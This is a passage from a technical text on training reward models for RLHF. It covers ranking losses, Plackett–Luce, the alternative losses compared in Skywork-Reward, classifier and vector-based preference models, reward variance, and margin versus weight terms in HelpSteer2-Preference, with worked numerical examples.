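The losses so far treat each pair as a separate observation. But when an annotator ranks several responses to one prompt, the pairs are not separate, because each response belongs to several of them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) faced this problem at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, when they built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF to follow instructions. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

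About 40 contractors labelled the data. For each prompt, they rated 4 to 9 responses on a scale of 1 to 7, then ranked them from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues showed several responses at once to collect comparisons faster. Ranking $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, or 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. With 33,207 training prompts, that gives roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before ties. The labelling interface encouraged contractors to tie responses of similar quality, and the researchers dropped the tied pairs from training. *WebGPT* (2021), an earlier project on answering questions using a web browser, kept ties as soft labels of 50%.

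The loss for one prompt is the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over all its pairs:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_c,\,y_r)} \log \sigma\left(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\right),$$

where $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs. Without the division, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four. Lambert gives this as one of the reasons for averaging.

### Keeping a prompt's pairs together

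When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. With nine responses to a prompt, each response belongs to eight pairs. Shuffling spreads those pairs over different batches, so training can update the weights on the same text eight times in one pass. This repeats the data much as extra passes do, and the reward model also overfitted quickly when trained for more than one pass.

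The researchers solved this by putting all of a prompt's pairs in the same batch. Training then computes the $K$ scores, adds up the gradients from all the pairs and updates the weights once. Each batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs, so one pass over the training set took only about 520 updates.

Joint batches also save computation. If every pair went through the network separately, nine responses would need 72 passes, two for each of the 36 pairs. A joint batch needs nine passes, because each response's score can be reused in all eight of its pairs.

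Ouyang and colleagues report much better validation accuracy and loss, which they attribute to the model no longer overfitting. The averaging may also have helped, since shuffled pairs give more weight to prompts with long rankings.

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses also contain less information than 36 independent comparisons. Once an annotator has put A above B and B above C, the order of A and C follows. There are 362,880 ways to rank nine responses, and about 18 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of them. A single mistake can also make several pairs wrong. An annotator who accidentally puts the best of nine responses last gets eight pairs wrong.

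### Six losses from one ranking

Suppose an annotator ranks four responses to a prompt A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and a reward model gives them the scores A = 2, B = 1, C = 0 and D = 1.5. The model agrees with the annotator about the order of A, B and C, but it places D second rather than last.

| Pair | Score gap | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
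| A over D | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| B over D | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| C over D | −1.5 | 1.70 | 0.82 |

The model orders four of the six pairs correctly, but its mean loss is 0.65, close to the 0.69 that four equal scores would give. The last two pairs account for more than two thirds of the total loss.

D is the rejected response in all three of its pairs, so the total push on it is 0.38 + 0.62 + 0.82 = 1.82 downwards. C is pushed up by 0.82 in its pair with D and down by 0.12 and 0.27 in its pairs with A and B, for a total of 0.43 upwards. B's pairs with A and C cancel, leaving 0.62 upwards from its pair with D. A's total is 0.77 upwards. The four totals sum to zero because each pair pushes one response up and the other down by the same amount. Averaging over the six pairs divides each total by six, so the final push on D is 0.30 downwards.

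After training, Ouyang and colleagues added a constant to all the scores, as Stiennon and colleagues had done, so that answers written by the annotators averaged zero. This doesn't change the loss, which depends only on differences between scores. A positive score then means that a response scores higher than the average annotator-written answer. Rewards probably also started near zero, since reinforcement learning began from a model trained to imitate those answers.

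### Picking only the best

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had asked annotators for less. They showed four responses and asked only which was best. They chose four instead of two for a similar reason, to spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. If $y_b$ is the response that the annotator picked, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

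The paper omits the minus sign. The fraction is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two responses, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula.

In the example, the exponentials of the four scores are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 4.48, which add up to 15.59. If the annotator picks A, the model gave that choice a probability of 0.47, and the loss is 0.75. The loss pushes A's score up with a strength of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53, and pushes each other score down with a strength equal to that response's probability. B's score is therefore pushed down with a strength of 0.17, although the annotator thinks B is the second best, because the label doesn't record the order of the other three.

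Ziegler and colleagues also differed in normalising the finished scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one, which kept the scale the same each time they retrained the reward model. Shifting the mean is harmless, but dividing the scores changes the gaps between them, and therefore how strongly RLHF favours the better response at a given $\beta$.

### The probability of a whole ranking

The Plackett–Luce model, which R. D. Luce and R. L. Plackett developed in 1959 and 1975, repeats the softmax until it has used the entire ranking. The annotator picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until one is left. If $r_{(k)}$ is the score of the response in place $k$, then

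$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_{(j)}}}.$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. The first factor is the softmax from Ziegler and colleagues. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes that the model reduces to Bradley–Terry for two items and that adding a constant to all the scores leaves it unchanged.

For the ranking A, B, C, D, the model gives A a probability of 0.47 of coming first. With A removed, B's probability of coming first is 2.72/8.20 = 0.33. C then beats D with probability 1/5.48 = 0.18. The product of the three probabilities is 0.029, and the loss is 3.55.

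A model with four equal scores would give each of the 24 possible rankings a probability of 0.042, for a loss of 3.18. The example model is worse than this equal-score model under the Plackett–Luce loss, but slightly better under the average over pairs. The pairwise loss credits the model separately for placing A above B, C and D, while Plackett–Luce counts A's first place once, so the mistake about C and D has a larger effect on the Plackett–Luce loss.

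The three losses push the scores as follows, with the six pairs added up rather than averaged:

| Response | Score | Best of four | Six pairs | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +0.53 | +0.77 | +0.53 |
| B | 1 | −0.17 | +0.62 | +0.49 |
| C | 0 | −0.06 | +0.43 | +0.63 |
| D | 1.5 | −0.29 | −1.82 | −1.65 |

Both ways of using the full ranking correct D's score strongly. Picking the best of four corrects it slightly, and only because D's score was high relative to A's.

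Splitting a ranking of four responses into six pairwise labels is statistically flawed because it treats the labels as independent. Six independent labels can come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of these form a ranking. The others contain cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. When all four responses have equal scores, the pairwise model therefore gives more than 60% of its probability to outcomes that no ranking can produce.

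Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compare the pairwise loss with the Plackett–Luce loss in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that people rank according to the Plackett–Luce model and that the true score is a weighted sum of known features of the text. Under these assumptions, the estimates from both losses approach the true weights as the data grows, but those from the Plackett–Luce loss vary less. A developer with a lot of data would therefore need fewer rankings for the same precision with the Plackett–Luce loss.

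That advantage depends on people ranking from the top down. If an annotator instead works from the bottom up, repeatedly removing the worst response with probabilities proportional to $e^{-r}$, the same four scores give the ranking A, B, C, D a probability of 6.3% instead of 2.9%. The InstructGPT annotators rated every response before ranking them, so some may well have started with the worst. Ties are another difficulty, because the formula needs a complete order, while a pairwise loss can leave out the tied pairs. For data like InstructGPT's, splitting the rankings into pairs was a reasonable choice even if it wasted some information.

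### How often annotators agree

The annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired to test whether the results carried over to other people, agreed 77.3% of the time, even though its members had not taken the screening test.

Ouyang and colleagues split the training annotators into five groups, trained the reward model on four and tested it on the fifth to see whether it had learned the tastes of particular people. Accuracy was 72.4% for annotators whose labels the model had trained on and 69.6% for the group left out, so most of what the model learned applied to other annotators. But OpenAI had selected all the annotators partly because they agreed with its researchers, so the test is weak evidence about the wider public.

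A reward model with 72.4% accuracy may still be able to improve, even though annotators agree with each other only 72.6% of the time, because it can learn to predict the majority view on every pair, while individual annotators sometimes depart from it. If every pair splits annotators 84 to 16, two of them agree with probability $0.84^2 + 0.16^2$, or 73%, while a perfect reward model agrees with 84% of the labels. If instead 45% of the pairs are obvious to everyone and the rest split annotators evenly, annotators again agree about 73% of the time, but a perfect model also gets only 73% right. If annotators judge independently, the highest possible accuracy lies between 73% and 84%.

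In the same two cases, the lowest mean loss that any model can be expected to achieve on new labels is 0.44 and 0.38 respectively. A mean loss of 0.2 on training data with labels like these would therefore suggest that the model had memorised the labels, and on test data that the pairs were unusually easy, rather than that the reward model was excellent. Because of cost, only one person labelled most of the InstructGPT comparisons, so those labels cannot show which pairs people disagree about.

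Agreement rates also depend on the number of options. Ziegler and colleagues agreed among themselves on the best of four about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. That is 47% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. InstructGPT's 72.6% on pairs, where guessing would give 50%, is 45% of the way, so the two rates are similar after accounting for chance. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their hired annotators much less often, 38% of the time when judging which text was most positive and 46% for summaries.

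Lambert and Calandra (2023) write in *The Alignment Ceiling* that reward models often peak at 60% to 75% accuracy on held-out data. They consider it essential to find the true upper bounds for different kinds of preference data. Collecting several labels for each pair in a sample would be a cheap way to start.

### What later systems do with rankings

Many developers still turn rankings into pairs. Nectar, a public dataset, has seven responses per prompt, ranked by GPT-4. A full ranking of seven responses contains 21 pairs. *RED* (2024) converted Nectar's rankings into pairs to train its reward model. *UltraFeedback* (2023) also trained on pairs, and subtracted a margin based on the difference between the two responses' ratings. It set the margin to zero for datasets with only rankings, which makes sense because rankings don't show how much better one response is than another.

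The Plackett–Luce loss has also had some use. Lambert gives the Starling models, two early chatbots trained with RLHF, as an example. Rafailov and colleagues note that direct preference optimisation also works with Plackett–Luce when several ranked answers are available, so a developer can use whole rankings without a separate reward model.

In simulated robotics, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) trains reward models on several clips of behaviour ranked by a model that processes images and text. It aims to learn while collecting only one new run of at most 500 steps per round, because practising on a real robot is slow and can be dangerous. The extra precision of the full likelihood should help most when data is that scarce.

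*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls ranking losses a natural fit for reinforcement learning methods that sample a group of responses to each prompt and rank them. These methods don't require a ranking loss, though, since a reward model trained on pairs also scores every response in the group. Lambert thinks none of the many changes to the standard loss has become the best practice.

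## Skywork-Reward and the alternatives to the logistic loss

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) at Skywork AI compared the logistic loss with seven alternatives, keeping the data and the network fixed. They trained Gemma-2-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, on about 80,000 pairs with each loss. They then tested each version on RewardBench, a public set of prompts that each come with one chosen and one rejected response. RewardBench has four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

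In the formulas below, $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, $\Delta$ is the score gap, and $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ is the probability the model gives to the label.

| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | $-\log p$ |
| Focal | $-(1-p)^{\gamma} \log p$ |
| Focal with penalty | $-(1 - 2\max(p - 0.5,\, 0))^{\gamma} \log p$ |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\; m - \Delta)$ |
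| Margin mean squared error | $(\Delta - m)^2$ |
| Cross-entropy on single responses | $-\log \sigma(r_c) - \log(1 - \sigma(r_r))$ |
| Tempered logarithm | $(1 - p^{1-t})/(1-t)$, with $t$ negative |
| Temperature | $-\log \sigma(\Delta / T)$ |

Focal loss comes from image classification, where it makes hard examples count for more. It multiplies the logistic loss by a factor that shrinks as the model assigns a higher probability to the correct order, and shrinks faster when $\gamma$ is larger. Hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is zero once the reward gap reaches the margin $m$. Margin mean squared error is lowest when the gap is exactly $m$. These last two losses use the same $m$ for every pair, although annotators' ratings could supply a separate margin for each.

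The next table shows four of the losses with $\gamma = 2$ and $m = 2$, values picked for illustration. Each cell gives the loss, then the push, which is how strongly training widens the gap.

| Score gap | Logistic | Focal | Hinge | Margin mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.77 | 3 / 1 | 9 / 6 |
| 0 | 0.69 / 0.50 | 0.17 / 0.30 | 2 / 1 | 4 / 4 |
| 1 | 0.31 / 0.27 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
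| 4 | 0.018 / 0.018 | 0.000006 / 0.00002 | 0 / 0 | 4 / −4 |

Once a pair is well ordered, only the hinge loss has no gradient. The logistic gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, and the focal gradient shrinks much faster, to about a thousandth of the logistic one at a gap of 4. Margin mean squared error pulls the scores back together when the gap exceeds 2, so its target gap is the same for a brilliant answer and nonsense as for two answers of nearly equal quality. It can't fit a ranking of three responses, because if A is 2 points above B and B is 2 points above C, A is 4 points above C. Liu and colleagues present all the alternatives as ways to increase the gap, but on pairs that are already far apart, the hinge and focal losses increase it less than the logistic loss does, and margin mean squared error reduces it.

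The penalty in the second focal version focuses on near-ties. With $\gamma = 2$, the push jumps from 0.50 just below a gap of zero to 1.19 just above it, so a pair that the model has barely ordered correctly gets more than twice the push of one it has barely ordered wrongly. The tempered logarithm gives little weight to the pairs that the focal loss emphasises. With $t = -1$, its push is 0.14 at a gap of 1 but only 0.05 at a gap of −1, and it approaches zero for pairs that the model orders very wrongly. This effect resembles that of the allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues used.

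The temperature version changes only the scale of the scores. A network that multiplies all its scores by $T$ gets the same loss as before, so any difference in results must come from how training proceeds.

Cross-entropy is the only loss in the comparison that depends on the scores themselves, not only on the gap between them. If the chosen response scores 0.5 and the rejected one −0.5, the loss is 0.95. With scores of 4 and 3, the gap is still 1, but the loss is 3.07 because the rejected response has a high score. Training then lowers that score even if the rejected response was a good answer paired with a better one.

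### The RewardBench results

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered logarithm | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
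| Margin mean squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the logistic loss remains the best overall. They leave the reasons for future research.

The paper's conclusion is stronger than the table supports. The logistic loss comes first in none of the four categories and leads overall only because of its Chat score. Averaged over the other three categories, the temperature version and both focal versions are slightly ahead of it. The temperature version only changes the units, yet it scored 1.5 points lower in Chat and 0.7 higher in Safety, so a half-point difference between two losses is weak evidence about their shapes. Cross-entropy is clearly worse than the logistic loss, margin mean squared error and the tempered logarithm are probably worse, and the rest are hard to tell apart.

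The choice of training pairs may also have favoured the standard loss. Almost three quarters of them came from Magpie, a collection of synthetic conversations. Another reward model had scored five responses to each Magpie prompt, and the best and worst became the pair. Liu and colleagues also filtered a set of adversarial safety prompts, keeping only the pairs that an earlier version of their own model already ordered correctly. Close or difficult pairs, where a focal loss would make the most difference, were therefore probably scarce.

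### What better data changed

The same project varied the data while keeping the logistic loss. Gemma-2-27B scored 88.1 when trained on 700,000 pairs from other researchers, 92.6 with the 378,000 pairs Liu and colleagues started with, and 93.8 with the 80,000 they kept. In Chat Hard, the three scores were 71.7, 87.5 and 91.4. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B improved in the same order, from 86.9 to 91.8 to 92.5.

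Better data raised the larger model's score by 5.7 points, while six of the seven alternative losses finished within 1.5 points of the logistic loss. Cross-entropy, the seventh, scored 6.2 points lower, so a badly suited loss can do as much harm as a badly chosen dataset. Among the losses that worked reasonably well, though, the data mattered more than the choice of loss. These differences depend on which datasets and losses the researchers tried.

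A modest change to the training data, removing about 5,000 prompts, changed the score as much as switching between the logistic and hinge losses. The maintainers of RewardBench had told the team that these prompts might overlap with the test set, and retraining without them raised the score from 93.8 to 94.3. Overlap normally inflates a score, so Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with those in RewardBench.

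After further filtering, their larger model reached 96.8. They did not release it, partly because they could not tell whether the higher score reflected a better reward signal or overfitting to the benchmark.

### A classifier for single responses

Cross-entropy did worst in that comparison, but Sun and colleagues recommend essentially the same loss as an alternative to Bradley–Terry. Their argument starts from a property they call order consistency. A learned score $\hat r$ has this property if it puts any two responses in the same order as the true score $r$:

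$$\hat r(u) > \hat r(v) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad r(u) > r(v).$$

Here $u$ and $v$ each stand for a prompt and its response. The learned score is then an increasing function of the true score, which is enough for best-of-n sampling, as explained earlier.

To train a reward model by classification, a developer splits every pair, labels the chosen response 1 and the rejected response 0, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the prompt and a single response. The response's score is the log odds of label 1. If the classifier gives the chosen response a probability above one half and the rejected response a probability below one half, the pair is in the right order. Every misordered pair therefore contains at least one misclassified response, so the share of misordered pairs is at most the sum of the error rates on chosen and rejected responses. The developer can use any standard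 classifier, including decision trees, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss requires a model that can be trained through the difference between two outputs.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a model which agrees closely enough with noisy labels will usually agree with the true order. They assume that annotators make fewer mistakes when the true scores are further apart. The proof requires the model to agree with more than 85% of the labels, and even a perfect reward model would probably fall short of that on the InstructGPT labels.

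The classifier estimates how likely a response is to win against the opponents it meets in the data. This ranks responses correctly when their opponents come from the same pool, but it can fail when better responses meet stronger opponents. Suppose response A has a true score of 2 and always meets opponents that score 3, while response B has a true score of 0 and always meets opponents that score −1. A wins 27% of its comparisons and B wins 73%, so a classifier that learns these rates ranks B higher, although A would beat B 88% of the time. If both meet each kind of opponent equally often, A wins 61% and B wins 39%, which gives the right order, but the gap in log odds is 0.9 instead of the true 2.

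The Bradley–Terry loss handles the unequal opponents better because it accounts for their scores. If other comparisons connect the two groups, the fitted scores can reflect that A lost to a good opponent and B beat a bad one.

Sun and colleagues tested the classifier in 12,960 combinations of six language models, two prompt datasets (one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness), three ways of sampling responses, six levels of label noise, four amounts of data, three kinds of reward model and five random seeds. A publicly available reward model simulated the annotator, with an error rate set between 5% and 38%. The new reward models were small networks or decision trees that took fixed numerical summaries of the text as input. Each then picked the best of 500 responses, and the researchers measured how much the choice improved the score from the simulated annotator.

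Classifiers generally outperformed Bradley–Terry models, and their performance fell less as the labels became noisier. Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. When the label error rate was fixed and the number of labels varied between 5,000 and 40,000, the classifiers consistently did better.

Comparing responses to different prompts also improved the results, most of all when the two responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. In one test, reward models trained on the two middle-ranked responses out of ten often failed to improve the selection at all, and comparisons across prompts fixed much of this. Mixing prompts made less difference when the pairs consisted of the best and worst of the ten. Randomly sampled pairs had average score differences close to those of the middle pairs, so the problem is likely to arise in practice.

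Two differences might explain why the classifier did better than Bradley–Terry here but worse at Skywork. The best-against-worst pairs in the Skywork data probably have few wrong labels, and accurate labels favour Bradley–Terry in these experiments too. The Skywork data also mixes sources with different rules for forming pairs. One source, OffsetBias, pairs good answers with rejected ones that look well written but contain specific errors. How often a given kind of answer wins therefore depends on its source dataset, and a classifier can't correct for that. Neither project tested these explanations. A developer who samples two random responses from one language model has more reason to try a classifier than one who combines public datasets.

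### Cycles and joint comparisons

Scores, whether from a classifier or a Bradley–Terry model, always put responses in a single order. They therefore cannot match the cycle described earlier, with A over B, B over C and C over A. All three gaps would have to be positive, but

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

whatever the scores are. At least one gap must be zero or negative, so no scores can order more than two of the three pairs correctly. A different loss or a larger network does not help, because the limit comes from giving each response one number.

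Psychologists and economists have reported cycles in people's choices, but *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) notes a long debate about how common they are. A cycle can arise when people weigh different qualities in different comparisons, for example accuracy in one and clarity in another.

One way to allow cycles is to give both responses to a model together and train it to predict which is better. But the prediction can change when the responses are swapped, and comparing every pair of $K$ responses takes at least $K(K-1)/2$ passes through the network, or 120 for 16 responses.

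Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a compromise, the General Preference Model. It reads each response separately, like an ordinary reward model, but returns a list of $2k$ numbers (a vector) instead of one score. A fixed formula then compares two vectors. With two numbers per response, $v_i = (a_i, b_i)$, the log odds that response $i$ beats response $j$ are

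$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

Swapping the responses changes the sign, so their order cannot affect the prediction. For longer vectors, the model sums the same expression over successive pairs of coordinates, giving each pair a weight that depends on the prompt. The sigmoid turns the result into a probability as usual.

If both vectors have length 1, they are points on a circle, and $s$ is the sine of the angle from $i$ to $j$. With A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. A weight of 3 raises each probability to 93%. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which the second coordinate is the same constant for every response, so $s$ is proportional to an ordinary score gap.

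Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four small datasets of cycles, with 216 to 363 examples each. It predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, compared with 50% to 63% for a Bradley–Terry model. They compare the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing, but no scoring model can exceed 67% on complete cycles of three. No annotator had expressed these cyclic preferences. The researchers built them from UltraFeedback's ratings by switching criteria, so that A might beat B on honesty and B might beat C on helpfulness. The test shows that the model can represent cycles, but not that this ability matters for ordinary preference data.

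The gain on RewardBench depended on the size of the network. With a model of 2 billion parameters, the average rose from 74.9 with Bradley–Terry to 82.3 with the best of four vector lengths. With Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 90.6 to 91.9. These gains cannot come from modelling cyclic preferences, because RewardBench has only one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. They may come from easier training with a more flexible output. The score of 91.9 is also below the 93.1 that Liu and colleagues had reached with the ordinary logistic loss, the same base model and the same cleaned version of the Skywork data.

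Using such a model in reinforcement learning takes more work, because a response no longer has a score of its own. Zhang and colleagues sample several responses to a prompt and reward each according to its average log odds against the group. If the preferences form a cycle, there may be no best response, and the goal becomes a language model that no other beats on average. For the cycle above, that language model would write A, B and C each a third of the time.

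They trained Llama-3-8B in this way and with an existing method, using reward models of two sizes, and had GPT-4-turbo compare the trained models' answers with its own. After three rounds, the General Preference Model gave higher win rates than Bradley–Terry in all four settings, but also longer answers. After correction for length, its win rates were lower in all four. In one setting, its answers averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for Bradley–Terry, and its corrected win rate was 39.0%, compared with 40.4%.

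*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) both take up the General Preference Model and object to scalar scores because such scores rule out cyclic preferences.

Joint comparison may also help without cycles, since a model that sees two responses side by side can look for the difference between them. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *ReinDriveGen*, trained a joint model to judge how realistic the vehicles in generated driving videos look. A network first summarises each image of a vehicle, and a small head then reads both summaries in both orders. With outputs $s_{12}$ and $s_{21}$, the predicted preference is

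$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\left(\frac{s_{12} - s_{21}}{2}\right),$$

which again guarantees consistent answers when the images swap places. The joint model ordered 95% of the test pairs correctly. A model that scored each image separately ordered 91% correctly.

The labels came from three quality levels the researchers had created, so preference cycles cannot explain the difference. However, the separate scores were at a disadvantage because their output head restricted them to between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores was therefore at most 1, which limited the predicted probability to 73% and kept the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap at 0.27 or more, even for perfectly ordered pairs. A fairer comparison would remove this restriction.

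For each scene, the *ReinDriveGen* system generates 16 candidate videos, compares all 120 pairs and rewards each video by its share of wins. An 80% win rate in one group may mean much better videos than 80% in another, so the rewards do not show whether the generator is improving. To track that, the researchers had to compare new videos with those from the original generator.

### Accurate but slow to teach

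RewardBench and most similar tests measure pairwise accuracy, which ignores the size of the score gaps. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show why this can mislead anyone using the scores for reinforcement learning. They study reward variance, the variance of the scores over the responses a particular language model tends to write to a prompt. It equals half the average squared score gap between two such responses. If the likely responses all get nearly the same score, training gets little signal, even if the scores rank them perfectly.

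Suppose a language model answers a prompt with A or B about equally often and hardly ever with C. A is the best answer and C the worst. Two reward models, with scores limited to between −1 and 1, rate them as follows:

| Response | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 0.98 | −1 |
| C | −1.00 | 0 |

The first reward model orders all three pairs correctly. The second puts C above B, so its accuracy is 67%. In the simplest case, where the language model has one adjustable number for each response, reinforcement learning raises A's number in proportion to A's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting, this product is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 with the first reward model and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 with the second. The language model therefore learns to prefer A a hundred times as fast at the start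 with the less accurate reward model. Multiplying all the first model's scores by a constant would not solve this, because they already span the whole range, and almost all of that range separates C, which the language model rarely writes, from A and B.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times as long. The bound applies to the true quality of the responses as well as to the reward model's scores. They also prove that, for any starting language model, a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at improving true quality than one that gets almost every pair wrong.

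That second proof covers only the simple case with one adjustable number per response, and it assumes exact gradients, which nobody can compute for a real language model. The researchers report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. In some of them, training on a reward model with higher variance led to better results than training on the true reward. Accuracy still matters, because a reward model with large gaps in the wrong places quickly trains a language model towards worse answers, and lower accuracy makes that more likely.

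Stretching the scores separately for each prompt would restore the speed but also magnify the reward model's errors. Zhang, Fan and colleagues chose win rates over separate scores partly because training can turn negligible score differences into misleading signals.

The theory also limits what the two loss comparisons can establish. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy and Sun and colleagues measured best-of-500 selection, both of which depend only on the order of the rewards, not on the size of the gaps between them. Two losses can produce the same order with very different gaps, since margin mean squared error pushes every pair toward the same gap, while the logistic loss lets the gaps grow where the labels agree. Neither comparison would detect how this affects reinforcement learning. A fixed test set can't fully predict the effect either, because the same reward model can have high variance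 on one language model's responses and low variance on another's, as Razin and colleagues show.

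## Using the strength of a preference in HelpSteer2-Preference

A binary label is the same whether an annotator finds one answer correct and the other wrong, or likes both and slightly prefers the layout of one. The Bradley–Terry loss can still learn a wider score gap for the first kind of pair, but only indirectly, from annotators agreeing more often about such pairs. A developer can get the same information sooner by asking annotators how much better the chosen response is.

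In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) collected both preference strengths and individual ratings for the same responses, so that they could compare losses on matching data. Annotators first rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and also rated four other qualities. They then said whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could reject both responses as invalid, but they could not call a tie.

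Under the guidelines, annotators were to choose "slightly better" when the responses were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well, but differed slightly in clarity or formatting, or in ways that were a matter of taste. They were to choose "much better" when, for example, only one answer was correct. If two answers were otherwise equal, they had to prefer the shorter one. A loss that gives more influence to strong preferences therefore gives more influence to correctness and less to length.

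Three to five annotators judged most pairs. Wang and colleagues took the three most similar judgements of each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. They discarded 10% of the pairs because even those three judgements were too far apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. This left 6,766 pairs for training. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Much of that rise is automatic, since the procedure keeps the judgements that agree, but the losses below were still applied to unusually clean labels.

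The preferences followed the ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

### A margin or a weight

There are two simple ways to put the strength of a preference into the loss. A margin $m$ goes inside the sigmoid, and a strength weight $w$ goes in front of the logarithm:

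$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad L_{\text{weight}} = -w \log \sigma(\Delta).$$

Wang and colleagues set both $m$ and $w$ to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". They write both as $m$ and call the weight $w$ a margin term outside the logarithm. Some other papers also call the weight a margin, so a reader has to check the formula to know which loss a paper used.

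Differentiating with respect to the gap $\Delta$ gives the push on each pair:

$$\text{push}_{\text{margin}} = \sigma(m - \Delta), \qquad \text{push}_{\text{weight}} = w\,\sigma(-\Delta).$$

For a pair with a gap of 1, the plain loss gives a push of $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$. A margin of 2 raises this to $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, and a weight of 3 raises it to $3 \times 0.27 = 0.81$. The two changes have similar effects at this gap, but their effects differ more at smaller and larger gaps.

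| Score gap | Plain loss | Margin of 2 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 2.86 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 2.19 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The margin column is the plain column shifted by 2. The push falls to 5% of its maximum at a gap of 2.9 with the plain loss and 4.9 with the margin. A weight multiplies every entry in the plain column by the same number, so this point stays at 2.9.

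Dividing the push from the margin loss by the push from the plain loss gives a ratio that is close to 1 for a pair the model orders wrongly by a wide gap, and that approaches $e^m$, here 7.4, for a pair it orders correctly by a wide gap. A margin therefore adds most of its push where the model is already right. A weight triples the push everywhere, so the absolute increase is largest where the model is wrong.

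Wang and colleagues argue for the weight by comparing loss values. For a "much better" pair with a gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. They suggest that a margin loss this high on a correct prediction could make the model move away from it. The gradients don't support that explanation very well, because they are almost the same size (0.88 for the margin loss and 0.81 for the weighted loss) and both widen the gap. At a gap of −3, the sizes are 1.00 and 2.86, so the weighted loss corrects a serious mistake on a clear-cut pair nearly three times as strongly.

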